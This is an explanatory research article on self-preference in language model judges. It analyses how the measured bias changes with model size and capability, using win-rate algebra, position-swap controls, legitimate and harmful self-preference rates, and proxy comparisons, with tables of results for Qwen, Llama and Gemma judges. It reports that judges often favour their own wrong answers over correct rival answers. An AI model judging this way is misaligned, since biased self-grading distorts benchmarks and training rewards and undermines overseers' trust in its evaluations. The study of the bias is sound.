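# Does self-preference in language model judges grow with model size and capability, and what explains the trend?

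## What is self-preference in a language model judge, and how is it measured?

A language model judge is a language model used to score an answer or choose the better of two. The answers usually come from other models, but sometimes one is the judge's own. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to choose its own answers over those of other models. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) called it "self-enhancement bias", a term they took from social psychology. Researchers disagree about whether larger and more capable judges show more self-preference, partly because the term covers several quantities that need not change together.

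People use language model judges because human grading is slow and expensive. Zheng and colleagues built MT-Bench, a benchmark of 80 open-ended questions with follow-ups whose answers no simple program could check, and had models such as OpenAI's GPT-4 grade them. The practice has spread to medicine. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) cites a review that found that OpenAI's models were the most common judges in medical AI benchmarks.

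Judges also supply the reward signal in training. Developers can train a separate reward model on the judge's verdicts or use the verdicts directly as rewards (*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, 2026). Sometimes the judge is the model being trained, as in *AudioRSI* (2026), a training method for models that reason about sound, which uses a copy of the model's own weights as the critic. Self-revision involves no training. Under the method in *CriticGen* (2026), a model scores its answer, lists the weaknesses and rewrites the answer. A judge that favours its own text would misrank the models in a benchmark. In training and revision, the errors could compound, because each skewed verdict shapes the next answer, which the same model then judges again.

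### One comparison, run twice

A judge can grade a single answer or compare a pair. In a pairwise comparison, the model and a rival model first answer the same question. The experimenter then gives the first model a new prompt containing the question, the two answers labeled A and B, and an instruction to decide impartially which is better. The prompt does not say which model wrote which answer. The judge replies A, B or, in some designs, "tie". Some researchers record only this reply, while others record the probability the judge assigns to each letter, such as 0.8 for A.

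Then the experimenter swaps the answers and asks again, because many judges favour an answer for its place in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested this with pairs of nearly identical answers, made by asking GPT-3.5 each question twice. GPT-4 gave consistent verdicts in 65% of cases and favoured whichever answer came first in another 30%. This is a hard test because, as *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes, position matters most when two answers are close in quality. Newer judges are also affected. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs after a swap, and Meta's Llama 3 8B on 76.2%. The favoured position also varies between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 strongly favoured the second answer, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash showed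 almost no preference for either position.

A little algebra shows what the swap achieves. *The Format is the Filter* (2026) turns each verdict into a number, from +2 (the first answer is much better) to −2 (the second is much better). Let *q* be the judge's preference for a particular answer and *b* its preference for the first slot. When that answer stands first, the verdict is *q* + *b*. After the swap the preference for the answer changes sign and the preference for the slot does not, so the verdict is −*q* + *b*. Hence

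*q* = (first verdict − second verdict) / 2, and *b* = (first verdict + second verdict) / 2.

Suppose a judge returns +2 with its own answer in front and +1 with the rival's answer in front. Then *q* is 0.5 and *b* is 1.5, and most of the margin in the first run came from the slot. (The calculation assumes that the steps on the scale are equally wide.)

To get a single verdict from the two runs, Zheng and colleagues count a win only if the same answer wins in both orders, and treat inconsistent results as a tie. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) uses the same rule with GPT-5.1 as its judge. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025), Chen, Wei and colleagues also count a win if one run has a winner and the other ends in a tie. A third option is to average the judge's probabilities over the two orders.

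The choice of rule can affect the measured trend. A judge that always picks the first answer never picks its own answer in both orders, so the strict rule gives it a self-preference rate of 0%, while averaging gives it 50%. If small judges follow position more than large ones do, the strict rule lowers the small judges' rates and can make self-preference appear to grow with size when averaging would show no growth.

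### Size, capability and family

Size here means the number of a model's parameters, the values that training adjusts. Capability means how well the model performs the task itself, usually measured as the share of questions it answers correctly. Within one family of models the two tend to rise together, but one can change without the other. Chen and colleagues include Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 among their judges, and both have 70 billion parameters, so parameter count cannot explain any difference in how those two behave.

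For recent models, size is often unknown or ambiguous. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists 20 models with their sizes, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's is given as "undisclosed". DeepSeek-V3.2 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them at a time, because it routes each piece of text through a small part of the network. It is nearly ten times as large as Llama 3.3 70B by total parameters, but about half as large by active parameters. Clean comparisons of size therefore rely on open model families such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a 2024 series that runs from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

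Skill at judging differs from skill at solving problems, since a model might solve few problems and still recognize the better of two solutions. Yang and colleagues measure judging skill separately by giving each judge pairs of answers that differ widely in quality and counting how often it picks the better one.

Self-preference also needs separating from a preference for the judge's family. GPT-4o might favour text by GPT-3.5 because the two share a developer and perhaps much of their training data. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, model the score that a judge gives an answer as a sum of parts:

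score = judge's general leniency + sensitivity × reference score + self term + family term.

Their full equation also adjusts for which aspect of quality the judge is scoring. The reference score comes from an independent grader, such as a human. The self term applies only when the judge wrote the answer, and the family term only when a sibling model did. To estimate both terms, an experiment needs answers from siblings and from outsiders. If every rival comes from another company, the results can't show whether a judge favors its family's style or its own answers in particular. If the only rival is a sibling, favoring the family style raises both scores, so the effect may cancel out.

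### Why the raw rate cannot show bias

The simplest measure is the self-preference rate, the share of comparisons in which the judge chooses its own answer, regardless of the quality of the two answers. This rate can rise even if the judge always picks the better answer. For example, suppose such a judge compares its answers with a rival's on 1,000 questions, and exactly one of the two answers to each question is correct. If the judge's own answer is correct on 300 questions, it chooses itself 300 times, a rate of 30%. If its developer then trains it to answer better and it is correct on 700 questions, the rate rises to 70%.

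The rate at which a judge prefers its own answers also rises when the rival model is weaker. Chen and colleagues therefore compare every judge's answers with those of the same rivals on the same questions. This makes the rates comparable across judges, but a judge that writes better answers will still have a higher rate.

Poor answers from a judge can also hide its bias. In a simulation by Spiliopoulou and colleagues, a judge's score is 0.8 times the true quality of an answer, plus 0.25 if the answer is its own. If the judge's answer has a true quality of 0.4 and a rival's has 0.7, the judge scores them 0.57 and 0.56. It looks even-handed although it added 0.25 to its own answer's score.

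Both cases lack a reference verdict, an outside standard for which answer is better. An answer key can supply one in mathematics, and a set of tests can do so for code. For essays or advice, researchers use human raters or a panel of other models, whose errors then affect the measurement. Similarly, Ansari and colleagues' main measure compares the rank a judge gives its own answer with the average rank other judges give the same answer. They hold the answer fixed and change the judge because the rate at which a judge's own answers win "combines response quality with judging behavior".

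### Two errors inside one number

A reference verdict on which answer is better makes it possible to split a judge's bias into parts. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) does this with three quantities. Accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge's own answer is better, so unlike an exam score, it depends on the rival. The harmful rate is how often the judge chooses its own answer when the rival's is better, and the legitimate rate is how often it does so when its own is better.

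The judge's overall self-preference rate combines the last two, each with its proper weight:

self-preference rate = accuracy × legitimate rate + (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate.

Bias is the amount by which this rate exceeds what the judge's answers deserve, that is, the self-preference rate minus accuracy. Subtracting and rearranging gives

bias = (1 − accuracy) × harmful rate − accuracy × (1 − legitimate rate).

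The first product is undeserved credit that the judge gives itself, and the second is deserved credit that it fails to give itself. The following numbers are invented to show how the formula works.

| Invented example | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 30% | 80% |
| Harmful rate | 40% | 70% |
| Legitimate rate | 80% | 95% |
| Unearned credit | 0.70 × 0.40 = 28 points | 0.20 × 0.70 = 14 points |
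| Unrecognised merit | 0.30 × 0.20 = 6 points | 0.80 × 0.05 = 4 points |
| Bias | +22 points | +10 points |
| Self-preference rate | 52% | 90% |

The strong judge chooses its own answer far more often than the weak judge does. When its own answer is the worse one, it is also much more likely than the weak judge to choose it. Its bias is still less than half the weak judge's, because its answer is so seldom the worse one. Two researchers could correctly report opposite trends from this pair of judges, depending on which measure they used.

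The legitimate rate in the formula is easy to confuse with the "legitimate self-preference ratio" that Chen and colleagues report. The rate is the share of the pairs the judge deserved to win that it awarded to itself, while the ratio is the share of the pairs it awarded to itself that it deserved to win. For the invented weak judge, the rate is 80% but the ratio is only 46% (24 of 52 points). For the strong judge, they are 95% and 84%.

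A bias near zero doesn't show that a judge is good either, because the two errors can cancel. If a judge tosses a coin, its harmful and legitimate rates are both 50%, and the formula reduces to 50% minus accuracy. Such a judge has no preference for its own text, yet its measured bias is +30 points if its answers deserve to win 20% of the time and −30 if they deserve to win 80% of the time. Measured bias can therefore shrink as models improve merely because random errors raise it for weak answerers and lower it for strong ones. Any measure that subtracts deserved wins from claimed wins has this property, including the difference from a panel's verdict that *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses.

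### Three meanings of growth

Asking whether self-preference grows can mean asking about the raw rate, which is how often judges choose their own answers, deservedly or not. We should expect this rate to rise in stronger judges that work well, as in the example of the faultless judge, so a rise is not by itself cause for alarm.

The question can also be about the harmful rate, which is measured only on pairs where the judge's own answer deserved to lose. If this rate rises with capability, a strong judge is less likely than a weak one to concede when it is wrong. The number of times it wrongly prefers its own answer may still fall, as it does in the table, because strong models are wrong less often. The rate matters to someone who uses a judge to catch a model's rare remaining mistakes, while the number may matter more to someone who wants a fair average over a whole benchmark.

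A high harmful rate does not prove that authorship matters, because the question may be hard and the wrong answer persuasive whoever wrote it. The last meaning of growth concerns excess self-preference, which is how much more often a judge chooses its own inferior answer than a comparable inferior answer by another model. Roytburg and colleagues estimate it by replacing the judge's answer with a proxy, an answer by another model that had the same outcome. If the strong judge in the table also chose other models' wrong answers 70% of the time, its excess would be zero, and its harmful rate would reflect poor judgement on hard questions. Yang and colleagues instead use pairs of answers of roughly equal quality and subtract how often the judge chooses a preselected answer when it wrote neither. Growth in the excess would be evidence that something about a judge's own text sways it more as models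 improve, whether that is the style, the reasoning or the judge's recognition that it wrote the text.

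## Do stronger judges choose their own answers more often because the answers are better?

The claim that strong judges favour themselves goes back to a 2023 study with three judges and a modest number of human votes. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Anthropic's Claude compare six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions. They then compared the win rate each judge gave each model with the rate human voters gave it. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than the humans did, and Claude gave itself one about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself.

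These gaps are measured against human votes, so they already account for quality as people see it, but they could still arise without any bias. Suppose people choose the best model's answers 70% of the time because they disagree among themselves, while a more consistent judge with the same taste chooses them 80% of the time. That judge would raise the best model's win rate whichever model was best, so if the judge is itself the best model, it appears to favour itself. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some other models. Because they had little data and the differences were small, they said they could not tell whether the judges had a self-enhancement bias. They also thought a controlled experiment would be difficult, since it is hard to rewrite an answer in another model's style without changing its quality.

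Self-preference didn't rise steadily with capability across the three judges either, since GPT-4 was the most capable but had a smaller gap than Claude. Even so, Chen and colleagues cite the paper, along with three from 2024, as evidence that self-preference is usually more pronounced in larger and more capable models. In their own experiment, they test how much of that pattern better answers can explain.

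### Eleven judges and seven fixed opponents

The judges were open models released in 2024: Qwen2.5 at 3, 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters, Meta's Llama 3 series at 3, 8 and 70 billion (with two versions at the largest size), and Google's Gemma 2 at 9 and 27 billion. Their opponents were Llama 3.2 1B, Gemma 2 2B, Mistral 7B, Mistral Small, Microsoft's Phi-3.5, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. Every judge compared its own answers with those of all seven opponents on the same questions. Some earlier studies drew judges and opponents from a single pool, so each judge had a slightly different set of opponents because it could not be its own.

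Chen and colleagues chose tasks whose answers could be checked independently of the judge. MATH500 is a set of 500 mathematics problems with known answers. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of factual knowledge, from which they drew 1,000 questions at random. MBPP+ consists of short programming exercises, and an answer is correct if the program passes a set of tests.

For each pair, the judge replied with a single letter, A, B or T for a tie, without reasoning first, though a separate experiment let some judges reason before the verdict. The researchers took the letter the model gave the highest probability. They then merged the verdicts from the two answer orders, counting opposed verdicts as a tie and a win plus a tie as a win. Finally, they averaged each judge's self-preference rate over the seven opponents. A judge that often calls a tie therefore has a low rate, however good its answers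 are.

Judging accuracy here is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the correct answer, counting only pairs with exactly one correct answer. When both answers are correct, a preference may reflect style, and when both are wrong, the answer key doesn't show which is better.

### How the rate rises

Across the eleven judges, the self-preference rate rose with task accuracy, with correlations of 0.801 on MATH500, 0.817 on MMLU and 0.771 on MBPP+. Judging accuracy also rose with task accuracy, with correlations of 0.795, 0.708 and 0.899 respectively. Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models choose their own answers more often mainly because those answers are better, and that the models judge well enough to recognize this.

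The individual judges show a less regular pattern. All figures in this table are percentages.

| Judge | MATH500: self-preference rate | MATH500: judging accuracy | MMLU: self-preference rate | MMLU: judging accuracy | MBPP+: self-preference rate | MBPP+: judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.9 | 52.0 | 5.0 | 53.2 | 6.5 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 66.9 | 22.9 | 55.9 | 7.7 | 52.6 |
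| Llama 3.1 70B | 40.6 | 78.2 | 39.1 | 70.1 | 37.0 | 65.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38.3 | 82.2 | 57.5 | 79.8 | 35.1 | 73.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 15.0 | 66.8 | 16.8 | 51.2 | 12.8 | 63.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 26.5 | 71.4 | 18.5 | 52.7 | 11.2 | 59.9 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.7 | 54.1 | 5.4 | 47.3 | 10.6 | 49.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 35.5 | 82.7 | 29.1 | 60.6 | 28.9 | 69.2 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 31.9 | 73.8 | 40.1 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 73.2 |
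| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.3 | 90.6 | 62.2 | 76.2 | 27.1 | 74.8 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55.2 | 92.4 | 52.5 | 78.1 | 30.7 | 76.7 |

In the Qwen family, the rate at which judges choose their own answers on code rises only from 28.9% at 7 billion parameters to 30.7% at 72 billion. Nearly all of the growth occurs between 3 and 7 billion. On MMLU, the 32-billion model chooses its own answers more often than the 72-billion model. Gemma 2 27B chooses its own answers slightly less often on code than Gemma 2 9B, and less often on all three benchmarks than Qwen2.5 7B, a model about a quarter of its size.

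Llama 3.1 and Llama 3.3 can be compared at the same size, 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.3 judged more accurately on every benchmark, by 4 to 10 points. Its self-preference rate was much higher on MMLU (57.5% against 39.1%) but about two points lower on the other two benchmarks. Parameter count therefore can't explain the 18-point difference on MMLU, and better judging did not always come with more self-preference.

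With only eleven judges, the estimates are also imprecise. By the usual approximation, a correlation of 0.80 across eleven independent cases has a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 0.95. These judges are not independent, since five are Qwen2.5 models and four are Llamas. The data make a positive relation likely, but they don't establish its strength or separate the effect of size from the effect of family.

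### The part that comes from steadier verdicts

Some of the rise in self-preference among the smallest judges probably has little to do with the answers. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 3B chose its own answer over that of Llama 3.2 1B, a model a third of its size, on only 6 of 500 problems (1.2%). Qwen2.5 7B chose its own answer over the same opponent's on 53.8%. The 3B model probably had more than six answers worth preferring. More likely, it often called ties or picked a different answer when their order was swapped, and the merging rule counts neither as a choice of its own answer.

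Judging accuracy does not seem to be subject to this penalty. The two judges with 3 billion parameters score between 47% and 54% on every benchmark. A judge that always follows position would score 0% under the merging rule, but 50% if accuracy were averaged over the two orders. The reported figures therefore look like averages, although the paper's formula for accuracy uses the merged verdict. If they are averages, position-dependent verdicts could explain both a small judge's low self-preference rate and its middling accuracy.

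The published averages fit this reading. Across the eleven judges, the self-preference rate has a correlation of about 0.97 with judging accuracy on MATH500, 0.96 on MMLU and 0.82 on MBPP+. Its correlation with task accuracy is lower on all three benchmarks. A judge can claim wins only if it follows the content of the answers instead of their position. There is also a more mechanical reason. Against a weak opponent, the judge's own answer is usually the correct one, so a vote for itself is usually a correct vote.

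The steep climb from 3 to 7 billion parameters is therefore poor evidence about self-preference. Results from larger models are more informative. Between Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, the rate rose by about 20 points on mathematics and 23 on MMLU, but barely changed on code.

### What the legitimate ratio can show

To test whether strong judges are right to choose their own answers, Chen and colleagues use the legitimate self-preference ratio, the share of a judge's votes for its own answers in which those answers were better. They compute it on the deciding pairs separately for each opponent, then average the results. Qwen2.5 72B reaches 97.3% on MATH500, 84.1% on MMLU and 85.1% on MBPP+. Llama 3.3 70B reaches 96.6%, 88.8% and 81.0%. (The paper's text gives slightly lower figures for mathematics than its tables do.) Small judges mostly score lower, with Llama 3.2 3B at 51.8%, 33.3% and 53.4%. The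 paper concludes from these results that strong models prefer themselves "mostly legitimately".

However, a very bad judge can still have a high ratio. If a judge always voted for itself without reading either answer, and its answer was the correct one in 95% of the deciding pairs, then 95% of its votes for itself would be legitimate. That is nearly the same ratio as Qwen2.5 72B's in mathematics.

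A short calculation shows what the ratio contains. Let *p* be the share of deciding pairs in which the judge's own answer is correct. Then, for any one opponent,

ratio / (1 − ratio) = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [legitimate rate / harmful rate].

The first factor depends only on the answers, and it grows as the judge's answers improve or its opponents' get worse. How the judge votes affects only the second factor, which equals 1 for any judge that ignores correctness, whether it always votes for itself or tosses a coin. For example, if a judge has a ratio of 97% and its answers were correct in 90% of the deciding pairs, it was about 3.6 times as likely to choose its own answer when that answer was right as when it was wrong. If its answers were correct in 97% of the pairs, it was equally likely to choose them whether they were right or wrong.

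The ratio can rank two judges in the wrong order. Of the two invented judges in the earlier table, the strong one has a higher ratio than the weak one (84% against 46%) only because its answers are better. The weak judge is twice as likely to choose its own answer when that answer is right as when it is wrong (80% against 40%), while the strong judge is only about 1.4 times as likely (95% against 70%).

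The real data include a case close to the judge that always votes for itself. Against Mistral 7B on MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B has a legitimate ratio of 99.1% and a judging accuracy of 98.8%, although it chose its own wrong answer in every deciding pair where Mistral was right. There were at most about four such pairs, because they make up 0.9% of no more than 432 votes for itself. That is too few to conclude that the judge can't choose a correct answer over its own wrong one, but it shows that the pairs that test a judge's fairness can have very little effect on a near-perfect score.

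For small judges, the ratio has a different weakness in that it rests on very few votes. Llama 3.2 3B chose itself against GPT-3.5 Turbo on five of the 500 mathematics problems, so at most five votes decide its ratio for that opponent. The averaging gives this ratio the same weight as one based on many more votes. Llama 3.2 3B's ratios for the seven opponents range from 0% to 100%. The rise in the ratio from weak judges to strong ones therefore reflects better answers, possibly better judging, and a good deal of noise among the weak judges.

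### Weak opponents and a strong one

Most of the seven opponents were much weaker than the largest judges. Roytburg and colleagues note that such a mismatch can make a fair judge look biased toward its own answers. If judges choose their own answers because those answers are better, they should do so much less often when the opponent is strong. The percentages for Qwen2.5 72B do fall steeply against strong opponents.

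| Opponent | MATH500: self-preference rate | MATH500: legitimate ratio | MMLU: self-preference rate | MMLU: legitimate ratio | MBPP+: self-preference rate | MBPP+: legitimate ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 73.2 | 98.6 | 92.9 | 92.7 | 52.9 | 97.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 72.6 | 99.3 | 48.2 | 96.0 | 48.7 | 92.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 86.4 | 99.1 | 79.8 | 93.3 | 49.2 | 96.0 |
| Phi-3.5 | 50.6 | 100.0 | 35.4 | 93.0 | 24.1 | 90.9 |
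| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 56.4 | 97.8 | 56.1 | 87.8 | 12.7 | 83.3 |
| Mistral Small | 31.2 | 99.0 | 51.1 | 80.6 | 20.1 | 94.9 |
| GPT-4o | 15.8 | 87.2 | 4.3 | 45.0 | 6.9 | 40.0 |

On MMLU, the judge chose itself on 92.9% of questions against Llama 3.2 1B and on 4.3% against GPT-4o. A fixed preference for its own text could not produce such a large difference. The difference is therefore stronger evidence than the legitimate ratio that much of the raw rate comes from answer quality, or something that usually goes with it. Weak judges' choices follow the quality of their opponents less consistently. On MATH500, Llama 3.2 3B chose itself on 12.0% of problems against GPT-4o but on only 1.0% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker model.

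How much self-preference grows with model size also depends on the opponent. From Qwen2.5 7B to 72B, the rate on MMLU rose from 15.8% to 56.1% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only from 2.6% to 4.3% against GPT-4o. On code, the rate against GPT-4o fell from 13.8% to 6.9%. It rose clearly against GPT-4o only in mathematics, from 6.8% to 15.8%. The overall trend would have been much weaker if all seven opponents had been as strong as GPT-4o.

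The legitimate ratio falls as well. When Qwen2.5 72B chose itself over GPT-4o in a deciding pair, it was correct less than half the time (45% on MMLU and 40% on code). The averages across all seven opponents are much higher, at 84.1% and 85.1%, because the other six were weaker. Without GPT-4o, they would be 90.6% and 92.6%. For a judge that will compare its own answers with those of its closest competitors, the bottom row of the table is more informative than the averages.

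The ratio alone, whether low or high, doesn't show whether a judge is biased, because it also depends on how often the judge's own answer was the correct one. If Qwen2.5 72B was correct in only 20% of its deciding pairs with GPT-4o, a ratio of 45% would mean that it chose its own answer more than three times as readily when it was right as when it was wrong. The ratio also rests on few votes, since Qwen2.5 72B chose itself over GPT-4o on only 43 of the 1,000 MMLU questions, and some of those were not deciding pairs.

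### Votes that the answer key cannot settle

The legitimate ratio leaves out every pair in which both answers were right or both were wrong, but the self-preference rate includes them. An MMLU question has four options, so a model that guesses is right about a quarter of the time. Unless Llama 3.2 1B often failed to give a valid option, it is very unlikely to have been wrong on more than about 75% of the questions. Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer over that model's on 92.9%, so at least about 18 points of the rate must come from questions on which its answer was no more correct than Llama's.

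Those votes may still be fair. When two models choose the same option, one may explain it more clearly, and that is likely to be the stronger model. But the votes may equally reflect a taste for familiar phrasing. The judge could have called a tie, so its vote shows some preference, but an answer key can't show whether that preference was deserved. The finding that strong models' votes for themselves are mostly legitimate therefore applies only to pairs where the answer key favors one answer, while the rise in the raw rate also includes other pairs.

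### Are better answerers better judges?

Chen and colleagues also argue that stronger models can recognise the better answer. The strong correlations between task accuracy and judging accuracy do not establish this, because every pair included the judge's own answer. Judges that always chose their own answers would also produce a strong correlation. Each one's judging accuracy would equal the share of deciding pairs in which its own answer was correct, and that share rises with task accuracy.

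The real judges' votes against GPT-4o show that they are not so simple, and how much their accuracy depends on the opponent. On MMLU, in pairs with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 7B judged correctly 74.8% of the time, the 14B and 32B models about 65%, and the 72B model 60.4%. This drop does not mean that larger models are worse judges, because a weak answerer is seldom right when GPT-4o is wrong and can score well by nearly always choosing GPT-4o's answer. That strategy works less well as a judge's answers approach GPT-4o's in quality, and the deciding pairs that remain may also be harder.

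A cleaner test would have every judge compare the same pairs of answers, all written by other models. The accuracy of the judge's own answers would then not directly affect its score. Yang and colleagues' separate measure of judging skill follows this logic.

This affects the practical advice from Chen and colleagues, who recommend testing a model's answers in a field before using it as a judge there, and sending each question to the judge that answers best in that field. If the judge grades other models, this advice assumes a skill that they measured only in comparisons that included the judge's own answers. If the judge grades its own work, better answers do give it fewer chances to be wrong in its own favour, but the same study found that strong judges often did worse than weak ones in the cases that remained.

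### Tasks without an answer key

Most people use language model judges for tasks without an answer key, such as summaries, advice and conversation. Chen and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to these tasks for two reasons. First, whatever causes self-preference, whether familiarity with a style or the effects of training on preferences, is part of the model and should operate on any task. Second, open-ended work often contains parts that someone can check, such as the factual claims and logic in a persuasive essay.

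The second reason only partly supports the idea that the wins are deserved. If a strong model gets more facts right, its essays should win more often. But an essay's quality also depends on emphasis, tone and arrangement, and a model may judge these by the same standard it uses when writing. Unlike the answer to a math problem, these qualities can't be checked against anything outside the judge's own taste. Self-preference could therefore be larger on open-ended tasks than on mathematics, and less of it deserved, even if the causes are the same in both.

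Human votes can replace a missing answer key, as they did for Zheng and colleagues, but the result depends on who votes and how much they agree. Comparing the judge with several other judges, as well as with the voters, is one safeguard. If a judge gives its own answers a higher win rate than people do, and equally able judges from other developers give those answers the same higher rate, the gap probably comes from how models judge in general. If only the judge that wrote the answers gives them the higher rate, better answers cannot explain the gap.

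## When a strong model's answer is wrong, does it favour itself more than a weak model does?

Strong judges are usually right when they choose their own answers, but they may behave differently when their own answer is wrong and the rival's is right. Chen and colleagues call the rate at which a judge chooses its own answer in such pairs its harmful self-preference propensity. They calculate this rate for each of the seven opponents and take the plain average, so an opponent with few such pairs counts as much as one with many. The average tends to rise with the judge's task accuracy, clearly on MATH500 and MMLU and more weakly on MBPP+. Qwen2.5 72B, the strongest of the eleven judges, averaged 86% on MATH500 and just over 73% on MMLU.

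| Judge | MATH500: harmful rate | MMLU: harmful rate | MBPP+: harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.7 | 30.1 | 44.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.5 | 48.1 | 65.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 39.4 | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 34.3 | 73.4 | 44.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.5 | 47.6 | 41.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 63.6 | 46.9 | 39.6 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 57.5 | 53.7 | 46.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56.9 | 63.6 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 59.5 | 68.4 | 53.6 |
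| Qwen2.5 32B | 71.0 | 76.0 | 50.2 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 86.2 | 73.5 | 62.7 |

In mathematics, the rate's increase with size comes mainly from the Qwen2.5 judges, while the four Llama judges stay between 29% and 40%. On MMLU, the rate rises more steeply with size for the Llama judges than for the Qwen judges. On code, Llama 3.3 70B has almost the same rate as Llama 3.2 3B.

Chen and colleagues interpret the overall pattern as overconfidence. They think more capable models are more confident in their own responses, including the wrong ones, and warn that a strong model overseeing other models might reject answers better than its own.

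### A higher rate can produce fewer wrong verdicts

A judge with a higher harmful rate can still give fewer wrong verdicts. Of the two invented judges in the first table, the strong one had the higher harmful rate (70% against 40%) but wrongly favoured itself in 14% of all pairs, against 28% for the weak one. Wrong verdicts fall whenever the number of wrong answers shrinks by a larger factor than the harmful rate grows. A later reproduction by Roytburg and colleagues fits this pattern. On MMLU, they list 173 wrong answers for Qwen2.5 3B and 50 for Qwen2.5 72B, with harmful rates of 53.9% and 62.0%. Multiplying these gives about 93 wrong verdicts for the small judge and 31 for the large one.

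### What goes into the 86%

Much of the 86% comes from weak opponents. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B had a harmful rate of 100% against five of them, but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. On MMLU, its rate was 100% against Llama 3.2 1B and 20.7% against GPT-4o. Against GPT-4o alone, the MMLU rate doesn't grow with size. From the smallest Qwen judge to the largest, the rates were 58.7%, 13.5%, 31.3%, 27.2% and 20.7%.

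Argument quality, rather than self-preference, may explain some of the very high rates. On a four-option question, a small model will sometimes pick the right option by luck and explain it badly. A judge that prefers its own well-argued wrong answer is still mistaken according to the answer key, but it may have chosen that answer because of the argument.

The harmful rates of the weakest judges have a different problem. According to the paper's formula, the harmful rate uses verdicts merged across the two answer orders. On MATH500, Qwen2.5 3B has a legitimate ratio of 100% against Llama 3.2 1B, which means it never chose its own answer over a correct one. Yet its harmful rate against the same opponent is 72.7%, so the two figures can't come from the same verdicts. If the harmful rates come from unmerged verdicts, a judge that always picks the answer in the same position would score about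 50%. Qwen2.5 3B's averages on the three benchmarks are close to that, at 57.5%, 53.7% and 46.6%, so its harmful rate may be mostly noise.

### Can a judge grade a question it failed?

A judge whose own answer was wrong has usually failed to solve the question. Roytburg and colleagues argue that it may therefore be unable to grade answers to that question, whoever wrote them. They compare it to a student who couldn't solve a problem unaided and, when the same problem appears on a multiple-choice exam, may guess or rely on superficial cues. A judge that did the same would often choose its own wrong answer, but would choose another model's wrong answer just as often.

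The harmful rate can't separate this from bias, because the judge's own answer appears in every pair. The same limitation applies to Mahbub and Feng's (2025) finding in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* that the three larger of their five judges lost more accuracy on reading-comprehension questions when their own answer was wrong.

### Replacing the judge's answer with a proxy

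Roytburg and colleagues (ICML 2026) add a comparison that leaves out the judge's own answer.

1. Take a question on which the judge's answer was wrong and the rival's was right. Show the judge both answers in both orders, and average the probability that it gives to its own.
2. Find other models that also answered this question wrongly. Their answers are the proxies. The match is on the outcome for this one question, so a proxy's author can be stronger or weaker than the judge overall.
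3. Put a proxy in the place of the judge's answer, opposite the same answer by the rival, and record the probability that the judge gives to the proxy. If there are several proxies, average the results.
4. Subtract the average for the proxies from the probability for the judge's own answer.

For each question, the difference is

*d* = probability for own wrong answer − average probability for proxies' wrong answers.

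For example, suppose a judge gives its own wrong answer a probability of 0.70 and gives two proxies 0.65 and 0.55. The proxies average 0.60, so *d* is 0.10. The judge was wrong to favour its own answer, but it would have made mostly the same mistake with another model's answer. The judge's excess self-preference is the average of *d* over all the questions, given below in percentage points.

A paired t-test then checks whether the excess is larger than chance would produce:

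*t* = average of *d* / (*s* / √*N*),

where *s* is the standard deviation of *d* and *N* is the number of cases. The test is one-sided, so a judge that favours other models' wrong answers over its own gets a *p*-value near 1. Because each subtraction uses the same question and the same answer by the rival, a hard question or a badly explained right answer affects both sides.

In comparisons with Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU, most of Qwen2.5 72B's apparent bias towards its own wrong answers did not depend on having written them. The judge gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 99.6% against Llama's right ones, and gave other models' wrong answers about 87.4% against the same right ones. The excess for its own answers was 12.2 points.

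### What remains after the control

The table gives the harmful rate that Roytburg and colleagues measured for each judge, in percent, and the judge's excess, in percentage points. Subtracting the excess from the harmful rate gives the rate at which the judge favoured other models' wrong answers.

| Judge | MATH500: harmful rate | MATH500: excess | MMLU: harmful rate | MMLU: excess | MBPP+: harmful rate | MBPP+: excess |
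|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 30.6 | −5.1 | 18.7 | −12.6 | 28.0 | −0.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.9 | −4.7 | 35.5 | 0.3 | 29.6 | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 28.3 | −2.1 | 46.8 | 7.3 | 37.8 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21.4 | −3.8 | 65.4 | 23.3 | 38.7 | 9.0 |
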